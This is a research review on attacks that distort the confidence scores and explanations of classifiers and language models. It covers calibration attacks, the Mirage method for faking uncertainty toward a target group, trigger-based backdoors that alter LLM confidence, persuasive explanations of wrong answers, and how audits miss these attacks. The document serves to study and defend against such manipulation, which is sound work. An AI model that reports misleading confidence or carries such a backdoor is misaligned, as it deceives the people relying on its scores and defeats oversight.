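| Random confidence | moves each towards a random target | 51% | 0.56 |

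The attacker in these tests could not see inside the network. The attacker's program tried changes to each image, checked the scores the network returned and kept the ones that worked, which took between 16 and 74 queries per image on average. A service that reports exact scores to anyone therefore gives an attacker the information this method needs.

Obadinma and colleagues also worked out the largest possible calibration error. With $K$ classes, the predicted class always has a confidence of at least $1/K$. If the model is right on a share $q$ of cases, the right answers contribute at most $q(1-1/K)$ to the error and the wrong ones at most $1-q$, for a total of $1-q/K$. For this network that is 0.99. The attack reached only 0.61, and Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of search steps. The search also stops once the two most likely classes are equally probable,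 and if those two hold nearly all the probability, the confidence is still about 50%.

The overconfidence attack increased the calibration error least because confidence had little room to rise above 92%. On some vision transformers, which were underconfident before the attack, it reduced the error, from 0.064 to 0.043 on CIFAR-100. Someone who tracked only calibration error would have thought the model had improved, even though its wrong answers had become harder to spot.

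Software for detecting manipulated images did worse against these attacks than against ordinary ones, which change the label. One detector, SpectralDefense, distinguished manipulated from normal CIFAR-100 images with 98% accuracy when an ordinary attack without access to the network had produced them. Its accuracy was 66% against the underconfidence attack and 51%, about the same as guessing, against the overconfidence attack. However, the same detector was at least 93% accurate on pictures of German traffic signs when the attacker used the network's gradients. The Grad-CAM heat maps barely changed in the examples that Obadinma and colleagues published, so a reviewer who checked both the map and the score would have had no warning from either.

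### Defending the scores

Obadinma and colleagues then attacked protected models with maximum miscalibration, again on CIFAR-100. All but the last row concern ResNet-50.

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training with calibration attacks | 84% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
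| Altering reported scores to mislead the attacker's search | 88% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Three leading robust networks (WideResNet) | 62–69% | 0.137–0.190 | 0.209–0.248 |

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for unintentional miscalibration, had no effect because it divides all of a model's logits by the same number, which can't correct an attack that raises some confidence scores and lowers others.

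Compression scaling is their own proposal and had the lowest calibration error after the attack among the ResNet-50 defences. It assumes that an accurate model is usually confident, so low scores probably come from an attack, and it moves them into a narrower range near the top. This lowers the calibration error but may not help a reviewer, because wrong answers that scored higher than right ones before the scaling still do afterwards. A model that gave every image a score of 88% would have a calibration error of zero here, but its scores would be useless for deciding which images to check. When there is no attack, compression also raises the low scores of difficult images, which a reviewer most needs to see.

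Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that ordinary adversarial training already protects confidence scores. Such training makes it hard to push an image across the boundary between classes, and an attacker who wants to lower confidence has to push it towards that boundary. For two classes, they calculate the confidence that a network settles on if it trains against attacks that can shift its output by $\beta$:

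$$\alpha=z-\beta\,(2z-1)$$

Here $z$ is the true probability of the class. If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the network reports 0.74, which makes it underconfident by 16 percentage points. This is why they think it also resists attempts to raise its confidence, since the attacker has to raise the score further. But in this example, an attacker who can shift the score by 0.2 either way can still choose any score between 54% and 94%, a range that includes most thresholds an organisation might set.

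Ledda and colleagues tested 23 robust networks and concluded that the protection is real. Galil and El-Yaniv had found no significant benefit, but they tested only one adversarially trained network, and its training method was meant mainly to improve accuracy. The three robust networks in the table fit the theory. The attack changed their calibration error much less than it changed the other models', but they were badly calibrated before the attack and wrong about a third of the time. A hospital using such a network would get more stable scores under attack, but even without an attack the network's answers would be worse and its scores less informative.

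### Mirage: right answers with low confidence

None of these defences applies when the provider itself wants the scores to be wrong. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. A regulator could count refusals, so the lender instead trains its model to report low confidence for these applicants. This lets it appear cautious while sending them to a review with extra paperwork and long waits, hoping that many give up.

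Their attack, Mirage, starts from a model that the lender has trained and calibrated normally. The lender chooses a target group and trains the model a little further. For each applicant $x$ with true outcome $y$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\log f(y\mid x)&\text{outside the target group}\\[2pt]\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,t_\varepsilon(\cdot\mid x,y)\bigr)&\text{inside it}\end{cases}$$

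Outside the group this is the ordinary classification loss, which rewards high confidence in the true outcome. Inside it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises any difference between the model's probabilities $f$ and a target distribution:

$$t_\varepsilon(\ell\mid x,y)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon+\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C}&\text{if }\ell=y\\[6pt]\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

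$C$ is the number of possible answers, and $\varepsilon$ is a small advantage for the correct one. A loan model has two answers, "will repay" and "will default". With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the correct answer gets a confidence of 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. If the lender abstains when confidence is below 0.8, it abstains on the whole group. A young applicant whom the original model would have approved at 0.95 now goes to review at 0.6, even though the model still correctly predicts that the applicant will repay.

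The advantage $\varepsilon$ keeps the attack hidden. Without it, the model's answers for the group become random guesses. On the credit data, accuracy within the group fell from 94% to 51% at $\varepsilon=0$. Because the group was small, overall accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, but anyone who tested the group separately would have noticed the drop. The lender would also lose a prediction it might want to use.

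Rabanser and colleagues ran Mirage on five datasets, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.10 and 0.20.

| Data and task | Target group | Share of data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, three classes | a rectangle within one class | 5.3% | 97.6% → 97.6% | 100% → 100% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 92.0% → 92.2% |
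| Faces, age bracket | white men | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 61.7% → 61.8% |
| Credit, repayment | under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 93.6% → 93.7% |
| Adult Income, above $50,000 | married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 76.3% → 76.3% |

Confidence scores for the target group clustered around the chosen level in every case, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The lender can define the group by any combination of features, or give examples of it without stating a rule, as the team did with the willows. The method also extends to models that predict a quantity. In a small test on artificial data, Rabanser and colleagues trained such a model to report a wide margin of error in a range they chose.

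They also prove that a provider could do something similar without training. It can add neurons to a finished network that respond only to inputs within chosen limits and add a fixed amount to the raw scores there, leaving outputs for all other inputs unchanged. For example, an applicant with raw scores of 3 for "repay" and 0 for "default" gets a confidence of 95%. Adding 2.6 to the "default" score lowers the confidence to 60%. The same addition would reverse the answer for an applicant with scores of 1 and 0, so this method is cruder than training. But it can make the false uncertainty part of the network, so a proof that the provider ran the network correctly would not rule it out.

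### What altered scores do to people's decisions

Mirage works through a threshold, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer misjudging anything. When a person reads the score, the effect depends on whether they notice that it is wrong and how they respond. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, using two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants had to say whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people could do with 65% accuracy on their own. They chose a city, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and then made a final choice.

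The supposed AI was a fixed list of answers, 70% of them right. Its confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around these averages. Everyone worked through ten practice photographs, answered questions about the AI, and then worked through 30 more photographs.

After the practice round of the first experiment, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Random guessing among the three options would have produced 33%. Most people thought the scores were about right, and participants trusted all three versions equally. Nobody had told them which of their answers were correct, so they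 had little evidence for judging the scores. People who review loans or diagnoses are often in the same position.

During practice in the second experiment, people read a statement that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three quarters then correctly identified a miscalibrated AI.

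| Average confidence of the AI | Help during practice | Switched to the AI's wrong answers | Did not switch to its right answers | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | no | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | no | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | no | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 60% (underconfident) | yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
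| 80% (overconfident) | yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

The fourth column looks worse than it is because it seems to include right answers that participants had already chosen themselves and so did not need to switch to. The differences between rows are still informative. Ten extra points of confidence raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 28% to 41%, or from about 2.5 to 3.7 of the nine wrong answers each person saw. Acceptance of right answers hardly changed. The gain from working with the AI fell by more than a third, although its advice was as accurate as before.

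The help reduced the acceptance of wrong answers back to 32%, but people also began to reject good advice, and the gain in accuracy did not improve significantly. People lost trust in the overconfident AI's predictions as well as its scores. On a seven-point scale, trust in the predictions was 5.2 without help and 4.4 with it, even though the predictions were the same.

The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. A more exact warning, such as "subtract ten points from every score", might have let people correct the scores and keep using the advice. The comparison between help and no help is weaker than the comparisons within each experiment, because the experiments ran one after the other and participants were not randomly assigned to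 them.

Guessing cities has no consequences, and Li and colleagues expect people to be more cautious in medicine. Every group also saw a score, so the results can't show whether people would do better without one. The experiments probably understate the danger in one respect, because they shifted the scores by the same average amount throughout, while an attacker using Galil and El-Yaniv's method would give the highest scores to the wrong answers. A reviewer could not correct for that by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

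### What accuracy and calibration checks can detect

An accuracy test checks only the AI's answers, so it misses any attack that changes the confidence scores but not the answers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the test would have measured 70% accuracy for all six groups. An organisation would have found the harm only by checking the final decisions that people made with the AI.

A calibration check uses the scores, but it can detect manipulation only if it includes the manipulated cases. An attacker who alters the images leaves the model unchanged, so if a hospital tests the model on clean images before installing it, the scores will look well calibrated, however badly the attacker distorts them later. To catch the attack, the hospital has to keep comparing current patients' scores with their eventual diagnoses. This would quickly expose an attacker who altered every image, but altering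 only 1% of them would barely change the expected calibration error.

Mirage is part of the model, so a check before deployment can find it. But the usual measure, expected calibration error, is an average and may be too coarse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an error of 0.01 to 0.03, because no real model is perfectly calibrated.

| Data | Calibration error before Mirage | After Mirage | Error in the confidence bin that Mirage targets |
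|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |
| Faces | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Adult Income | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |

On the two datasets closest to lending, the attacked models would pass an audit at a tolerance of 0.03. Only the error in the targeted bin reveals the attack, so the auditor has to check each bin separately. Confidential Guardian, the team's proposed safeguard, does this and adds a cryptographic proof that the scores come from the provider's real model.

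The CIFAR-100 result probably makes detection look easier than it is. The average error rose by 0.116, but willows are only 1% of the images and can't account for more than 0.02 of that. The extra training must also have disturbed the scores of many other images. A provider who avoided this side effect would raise the average error much less.

Even in the targeted bin, the gap between accuracy and confidence understates how underconfident the model is about the target group. On the credit data, the model reported about 60% confidence for people in the group and was right about 94% of them, a gap of 34 points, but the gap for the whole bin was only 11 points. This is because the bin also contains applicants for whom 60% is accurate. For example, if the bin holds 200 people from the target group, with 188 right answers, and 400 others, with 240 right answers, the model is right about 428 of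 600, or 71%, which is 11 points above the reported confidence. The lender could shrink the gap further by raising the confidence scores to 60% for applicants where the model is right only half the time. If 400 of those applicants replaced the 400 others in the bin, accuracy would be just under 65%, and the gap would be less than 5 points.

The lender can also use a milder attack. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the target confidence on the credit data is 75%, still below a threshold of 80%, and the error in the bin falls from 0.114 to 0.073. But the group's scores overlap more with everyone else's, so the threshold separates the group from the others less cleanly. Rabanser and colleagues found the same trade-off on all five datasets.

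The auditor also needs enough data from the targeted group. When the team removed members of that group from the test data, the attack became much harder to detect. In the credit example, a random sample of 1,000 loan applicants would include about 22 people from the group. If a bin holds only 20 people and the model is perfectly calibrated at 60%, chance alone produces a gap of 10 points or more between confidence and accuracy about half the time. A lender that supplies the test data could leave the group out, much as a company can choose the comparison data for a SHAP audit.

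Calibration is also harder to check for loans because the auditor needs to know who repaid. Applicants who give up during the review never receive a loan, so the lender has no repayment records for the people it drove away. The auditor would need records from before the attack, or data from another lender that served similar people.

An auditor can more easily compare how often the lender sends each group to review, as well as how often it refuses them, because this needs no outcome data. A high review rate does not prove manipulation, because a model can be honestly less certain about people who are rare in its training data. Calibration helps to tell the two apart. If the model's withheld answers for a group are right about as often as its scores imply, the uncertainty is probably real. If the scores are 60% and the answers are right 94% of the time, the lender should explain the difference,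 although Rabanser and colleagues point out that miscalibration can also arise by accident. The comparison works only if the auditor thinks of the right group, and few would think to check people under 35 with low credit scores who want to renovate their homes. It is better to start with everyone in the confidence bin where scores and accuracy differ most, and look for what they have in common.

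## Language-model explanations that defend wrong answers

A language model can write a fluent defence of any answer, including a wrong one. An attacker who wants reviewers to accept an error may therefore only need to instruct the model to argue for the wrong answer, or to rewrite the model's explanation before reviewers see it. Neither method requires computing feature attributions or modelling the reader.

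In *When AI Persuades*, Shutong Fan, Lan Zhang and Xiaoyong Yuan tested how much people trust such explanations. Their attacker can change only how the explanation presents the AI's answer, not the question or the answer itself. Their scenarios include a hospital tool that takes all its explanation templates from one central place and a financial assistant whose text passes through other software before reaching the customer.

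### Forty answers, thirty of them wrong

Fan and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions in many subjects. For each question, they gave the language model Llama 3.3 an answer, told it to assume the answer was correct, and had it write a short explanation. They varied the type of reasoning (such as an analogy or a step-by-step derivation), evidence (citations and statistics, equations, or neither), tone (neutral, flattering or empathetic) and format. Another language model rated how convincing the explanations were, and the team removed the least convincing ones.

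One sample question was about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI answered "upward movement of the epiglottis", although the epiglottis folds downwards. The explanation compared the epiglottis to a smart lid and cited a well-known physiology textbook, including its ISBN.

The 205 participants came from a US university and an online work platform. Each saw 40 answers in random order, 10 correct and 30 wrong, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. They also gave the main reason for each rating. To measure the attack's success, Fan and colleagues defined a trust miscalibration gap for each question $q$ and style of explanation $s$:

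$$\Delta T(q,s)=\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[T(u,q,e_B(q))\bigr]$$

$T$ is the rating that participant $u$ gives, $e_A$ is the explanation defending the wrong answer, and $e_B$ is an honest explanation of the correct one. If the wrong answer averages 4.8 and the correct one 5.0, the gap is −0.2. A clearly negative gap is desirable because it means that people trust wrong answers less than correct ones. A gap of zero is already a bad result because people trust both equally, and a positive gap means that they trust wrong answers more.

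In the formula, $e_B$ is an explanation without any special style, but in the experiment the explanations for correct answers used the same templates as those for wrong answers. The measured gap therefore shows how well people noticed errors, not how much trust the style added.

| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong / correct answers) | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, correct answers |
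|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% / 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% / 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI | 14.4% / 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

When participants said they had relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. Across all ratings, correct answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so participants noticed some of the errors.

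Fan and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge makes people more sensitive to errors. People who relied on their own knowledge did show a larger difference in trust between right and wrong answers, but only because they trusted the right ones more. They rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.47, about the same as people who relied on the explanation. The survey's wording may be responsible. The option for own knowledge read "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation", which suits someone who agrees with the AI better than someone who has caught it in a mistake.

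### Hard questions, medicine and citations

| Questions | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
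| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than correct ones, presumably because they could check them. On hard questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to a persuasive text when they are less sure of themselves. That would explain why the gap closed, but not why people trusted the wrong answers more. One possible reason is that exam writers design wrong options to attract people who half know the subject, so a wrong option may look more natural than the right one even without an explanation defending it.

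The medical result is worrying because a reviewer who accepts an error can do the most harm in medicine. But these participants weren't clinicians, and a doctor would know about the epiglottis.

People trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than plain ones in nearly every subject. In mathematics, equations worked about as well. A neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or empathy, and the two most effective combinations, with gaps of 0.91 and 0.86, both paired citations with a neutral tone. The exact ranking of the 126 combinations deserves little weight because each received only about 45 ratings of wrong answers on average.

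Fan and colleagues propose, but have not tested, software that looks up every citation and figure in an explanation and marks the ones it can't verify. This would catch invented references, but the physiology textbook in the swallowing example exists, so the software would also have to check whether the book supports the claim.

### How much the ratings prove

The difference between 4.53 and 4.59 was not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that trust was equal. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so any real difference is probably less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Trust was therefore nearly equal among people who cited the explanation.

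This is less clear as evidence about explanations, because participants chose which reason to give for each rating. Someone who recognised a correct answer could cite their own knowledge, which would take their rating out of the explanation group. The ratings left in that group come disproportionately from people who had no independent way to judge the answer.

No group saw wrong answers without explanations, which is the study's most serious gap. A wrong answer to a hard question might have scored 4.7 even without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that the explanations produced the trust.

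The survey also asked participants to rate their trust in the explanation, but the paper treats this rating as willingness to rely on the answer. A participant could admire a well-written explanation and still reject its conclusion, and the survey didn't require anyone to accept or reject an answer.

Finally, three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than users would tolerate in a working product, and average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. Reviewers who rarely see errors have less reason to be suspicious, so they might trust a wrong answer more than these participants did. But the frequent errors may also have lowered trust in the correct answers, making the gap in trust between correct and wrong answers smaller than it would be elsewhere.

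The comparisons by difficulty are the most reliable, because they use all the ratings and don't depend on the reasons people gave. When people can't check an answer, they rate a polished defence of a wrong answer about as highly as an explanation of a right one. It takes other experiments to tell whether the defence changes what people do.

### Wrong verdicts with and without reasons

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared AI verdicts given with and without explanations. In this MIT study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw reasons written by the language model GPT-3. Some of the verdicts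 were deliberately wrong.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding reasons raised it by another 0.32. The corresponding figures for true headlines are −1.72 and −0.72. Because the regression includes interaction terms, these two figures may be differences from the effects on false headlines, in which case belief in true headlines fell by about 1.0 and a further 0.4. On either reading, adding reasons increased the effect of the wrong verdict by 40 to 45%.

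Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. This is weaker evidence of persuasive power because they measured the size of the change, which is limited by a person's initial rating. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by at most one point if the AI confirms it, but down by three if the AI denies it.

Some of the explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. When a wrong verdict endorsed a false headline, readers believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This would help against careless explanations, but an attacker can build a valid argument on a false premise, and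 GPT-3 could already do this.

People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when the AI defended them. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference.

### Advice to take the slower road

*Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025), a short paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, measured choices, whereas the MIT study measured beliefs. Fifty people picked a route on a map that showed the travel time of each option. An AI agent then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and people could switch routes. Masters and colleagues had in mind a shop owner who pays to have drivers sent past the shop.

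Each agent misled people in its own way, and some did so without saying anything false.

| Agent's approach | How often people changed their route |
|---|---|
| Long, truthful remarks about traffic and distance in general | more than 43% |
| Comparison with slower routes only | more than 43% |
| General formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Flattery | 18% |
| A table ranking routes by speed, with no explicit explanation | 10.7% |

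Of the 50 participants, 44 (88%) changed their choice at least once. This is the paper's headline figure, but it depends on how many recommendations each person received, so the rates in the table are more useful. The last agent also recommended a route against the participant's interest, and the large difference between it and the first two agents suggests that explanations can change what people do. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the table also made the fastest route easier to see.

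Flattery worked poorly here, as it did in *When AI Persuades*. At the end, participants could choose an agent for their own car, and 78% picked one of the two that had misled them most often. The stakes were low, since participants received £5 for taking part and faced no penalty for choosing a slower road on a map.

### Arguments for and against the answer

If one-sided explanations persuade people to accept wrong answers, an obvious remedy is to also present the case against each answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this remedy in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using 125 high-school graduates and problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong,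 and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, which tests reliance better than asking participants to rate their trust.

The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. One group saw only the answer, the second saw the whole trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a justification that a different model wrote afterwards, and the fifth saw that model's arguments for and against the answer.

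| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | Said it helped them understand the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

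Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that traces and justifications increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people who saw traces judged just as accurately as people who saw arguments on both sides. Justifications raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. With 25 people in each group, every figure in the second and third columns is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

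The evidence is stronger for the comparison between the last two rows. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a justification as with arguments on both sides (a statistically significant difference). People who saw both sides also judged more accurately overall than people who saw only the answer, but they did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers (46.9% versus 54.2%). Providers therefore have some reason to show both sides instead of a justification. There is no evidence yet that showing both sides works better than showing the trace, except perhaps where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

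Participants found the justifications most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer and the actual traces least helpful, even though the justifications came from another model that had no part in solving the problem. This is a new case of a known problem, that explanations can be plausible without being faithful, and it gives providers a commercial reason to prefer justifications to traces.

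The arguments against an answer can be generic, reminding the reader that errors are possible without identifying one. In the published example, the argument against a correct answer to a calculus problem lists mistakes that a student might make but that the answer does not contain, such as forgetting a factor of one half.

A display of arguments for and against an answer would also be easy to abuse. A provider who wants people to accept the answer can write a strong case for it and a weak case against it, and the display will still look balanced. Palod and colleagues did not test this. It would be safer to have a second model, which the provider doesn't control, write the objections, but only if that model is good enough to find the real error.

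### When readers can check the argument

Model-written explanations do not always make people more gullible. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw a language model's explanation agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates for any kind of support tested.

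The type of question may explain why these results differ from those of the other studies. An LSAT question generally contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. A physics problem or a question about swallowing requires facts that the reader may not have. This explanation is consistent with the low trust in wrong answers on mathematics and logic that *When AI Persuades* reports, and with Danry and colleagues' finding on invalid arguments.

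*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether or not it was correct. It argues for scoring a justification by whether it helps people judge if the answer is right. A provider who adopted that measure would have to test explanations of wrong answers as well as right ones, which satisfaction surveys don't do.

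### Confidence in words and in probabilities

A language model's answer can also come with a confidence score, and there are two common ways to get one. The first uses the probabilities that the model computes for each possible next word or symbol. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. The second is to ask the model, which then writes something like "I am 90% confident". That number is part of the generated text and does not have to match the probabilities.

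Anyone who can rewrite an explanation can also rewrite the confidence it states. Fan and colleagues used stated confidence to persuade. One of their explanation styles expresses doubt, and their example gives an investment recommendation with "only a 65% confidence level". The model wrote that figure because the instructions asked for an explanation that admits uncertainty.

An attacker who can't edit the output can still shift stated confidence through the input. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, made small changes to questions and instructions, and in other tests added text chosen by an automatic search. These attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%. They often changed the model's answers too, so a reviewer might notice something was wrong. Most defences tested did not help, and some made matters worse.

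Tampering with a model's training can change its confidence without changing its answers. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) retrained four language models to behave normally until the input contained a signal chosen by the attacker. The models then spread their probabilities more evenly over the options while still preferring the same answer. A provider who tested such a model on ordinary questions, without the signal, would see nothing unusual. In its simplest version, the attack worked on 97 to 100% of test questions, depending on the model. On medical exam questions, the rate stayed high for three models but was 57% for the fourth. Any increase in uncertainty counted as a success, so these rates don't show how unsure the models became.

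Both of these attacks lower confidence, as Mirage does with a lender's scores, but misplaced trust requires high confidence in a wrong answer. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) found this overconfidence when experimenters planted false evidence in the input. In one condition, models chose the right action 37% of the time with an average confidence of 76%, though their confidence had been well calibrated on clean inputs.

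In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) changed models' confidence without changing their answers. They tested four models that answer questions about pictures, altering each picture slightly while requiring the written answer to stay exactly the same. They then compared pairs of right and wrong answers on confidence measures computed inside the model, such as the probability of the answer's words. Without an attack, the right answer scored higher in 72 to 83% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of questions. With an attack, it typically scored higher in fewer than 9%, so the models were usually more confident when they were wrong.

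Like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on image classifiers, this one requires knowing which answers are wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried a version that treats high-confidence answers as right and the rest as wrong. On the two measures they could test this way, right answers outscored wrong ones in roughly 29 to 44% of pairs, still below the 50% expected by chance. An attacker can therefore use the model's own confidence to choose which scores to raise.

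In one test, Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a confidence threshold for accepting answers automatically, so that only 10% of wrong answers would pass. Under attack, up to 85% of the previously blocked wrong answers passed. They also tried taking the confidence score from a separate model that reads the picture, the question and the answer. This worked when the attacker had no access to the second model, became less reliable when the attacker could query it, and failed completely when the attacker had full access.

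## Legal duties to explain and proofs that an explanation is honest

When a company uses an automated system to refuse someone credit or a contract, European and US law often entitles that person to reasons. The company writes those reasons itself, even though an honest answer might expose it to a lawsuit. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations computed after a decision therefore cannot serve the law's purpose.

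### Choosing among many explanations

The argument has four steps:

1. The law mostly demands explanations where the two sides have opposed interests. Engineers who debug a model all want the most informative explanation, but a bank gains from one that a refused applicant cannot contest.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Every explanation method has to choose what to measure, and different choices give different answers.
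3. The bank makes these choices. It selects the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and can defend each choice as reasonable.
4. The law wants explanations to build trust and to help people contest a decision or do better next time. Both purposes require a true explanation, and the bank has no incentive to provide one.

On this view, a bank can pick the most convenient of many respectable explanations, without needing to falsify a number or build a classifier with a hidden second branch.

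Bordt and colleagues showed how much choice a provider has in explaining a decision. They used four methods to explain one model's prediction for one person in the Adult Income data. A version of SHAP gave the first of the 12 features a large contribution, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have received the loan if you had earned €10,000 more". On the German Credit data, which has 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

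The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a person. On German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similar error rate had none.

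In one example, a classifier trained on the real breast cancer labels reached 96% accuracy, and another was trained on random labels. Their SHAP explanations were so similar that a reader could not tell from them whether a model had learned anything.

Several of these demonstrations concern individual cases, so they don't show how often explanations differ this much. But Krishna and colleagues found low agreement between attribution methods, which suggests that large differences are common.

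### How well the argument holds

The claim about opposed interests describes an incentive that not every bank acts on. A bank that discriminates by accident may want to find out before a regulator does. Bordt and colleagues also note that people have more reason to explain themselves honestly when they expect to deal with each other again. An applicant usually gets one explanation, but a consumer group that collects thousands could find contradictions between them. Bordt and colleagues count medical software as largely cooperative, but it can be less so in practice because its seller also wants hospitals to keep buying it.

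There is strong evidence that many explanations fit one decision, but they can all be true. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for each €1,000 of income and five for each year in their current job, subtracts one for each €1,000 of debt, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. A woman who earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 40 and is rejected. The lender can truthfully tell her that she needed €10,000 more income, €10,000 less debt or two more years in her job. If the lender also gives every man ten extra points, it will leave out the explanation that she would have been approved as a man.

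The explanation she receives is still useful if she wants to reapply, and it may reveal a mistake, such as counting a debt she has already repaid. Bordt and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too broad. It holds for discrimination, where the omitted explanation is the one that matters, but not for these two purposes.

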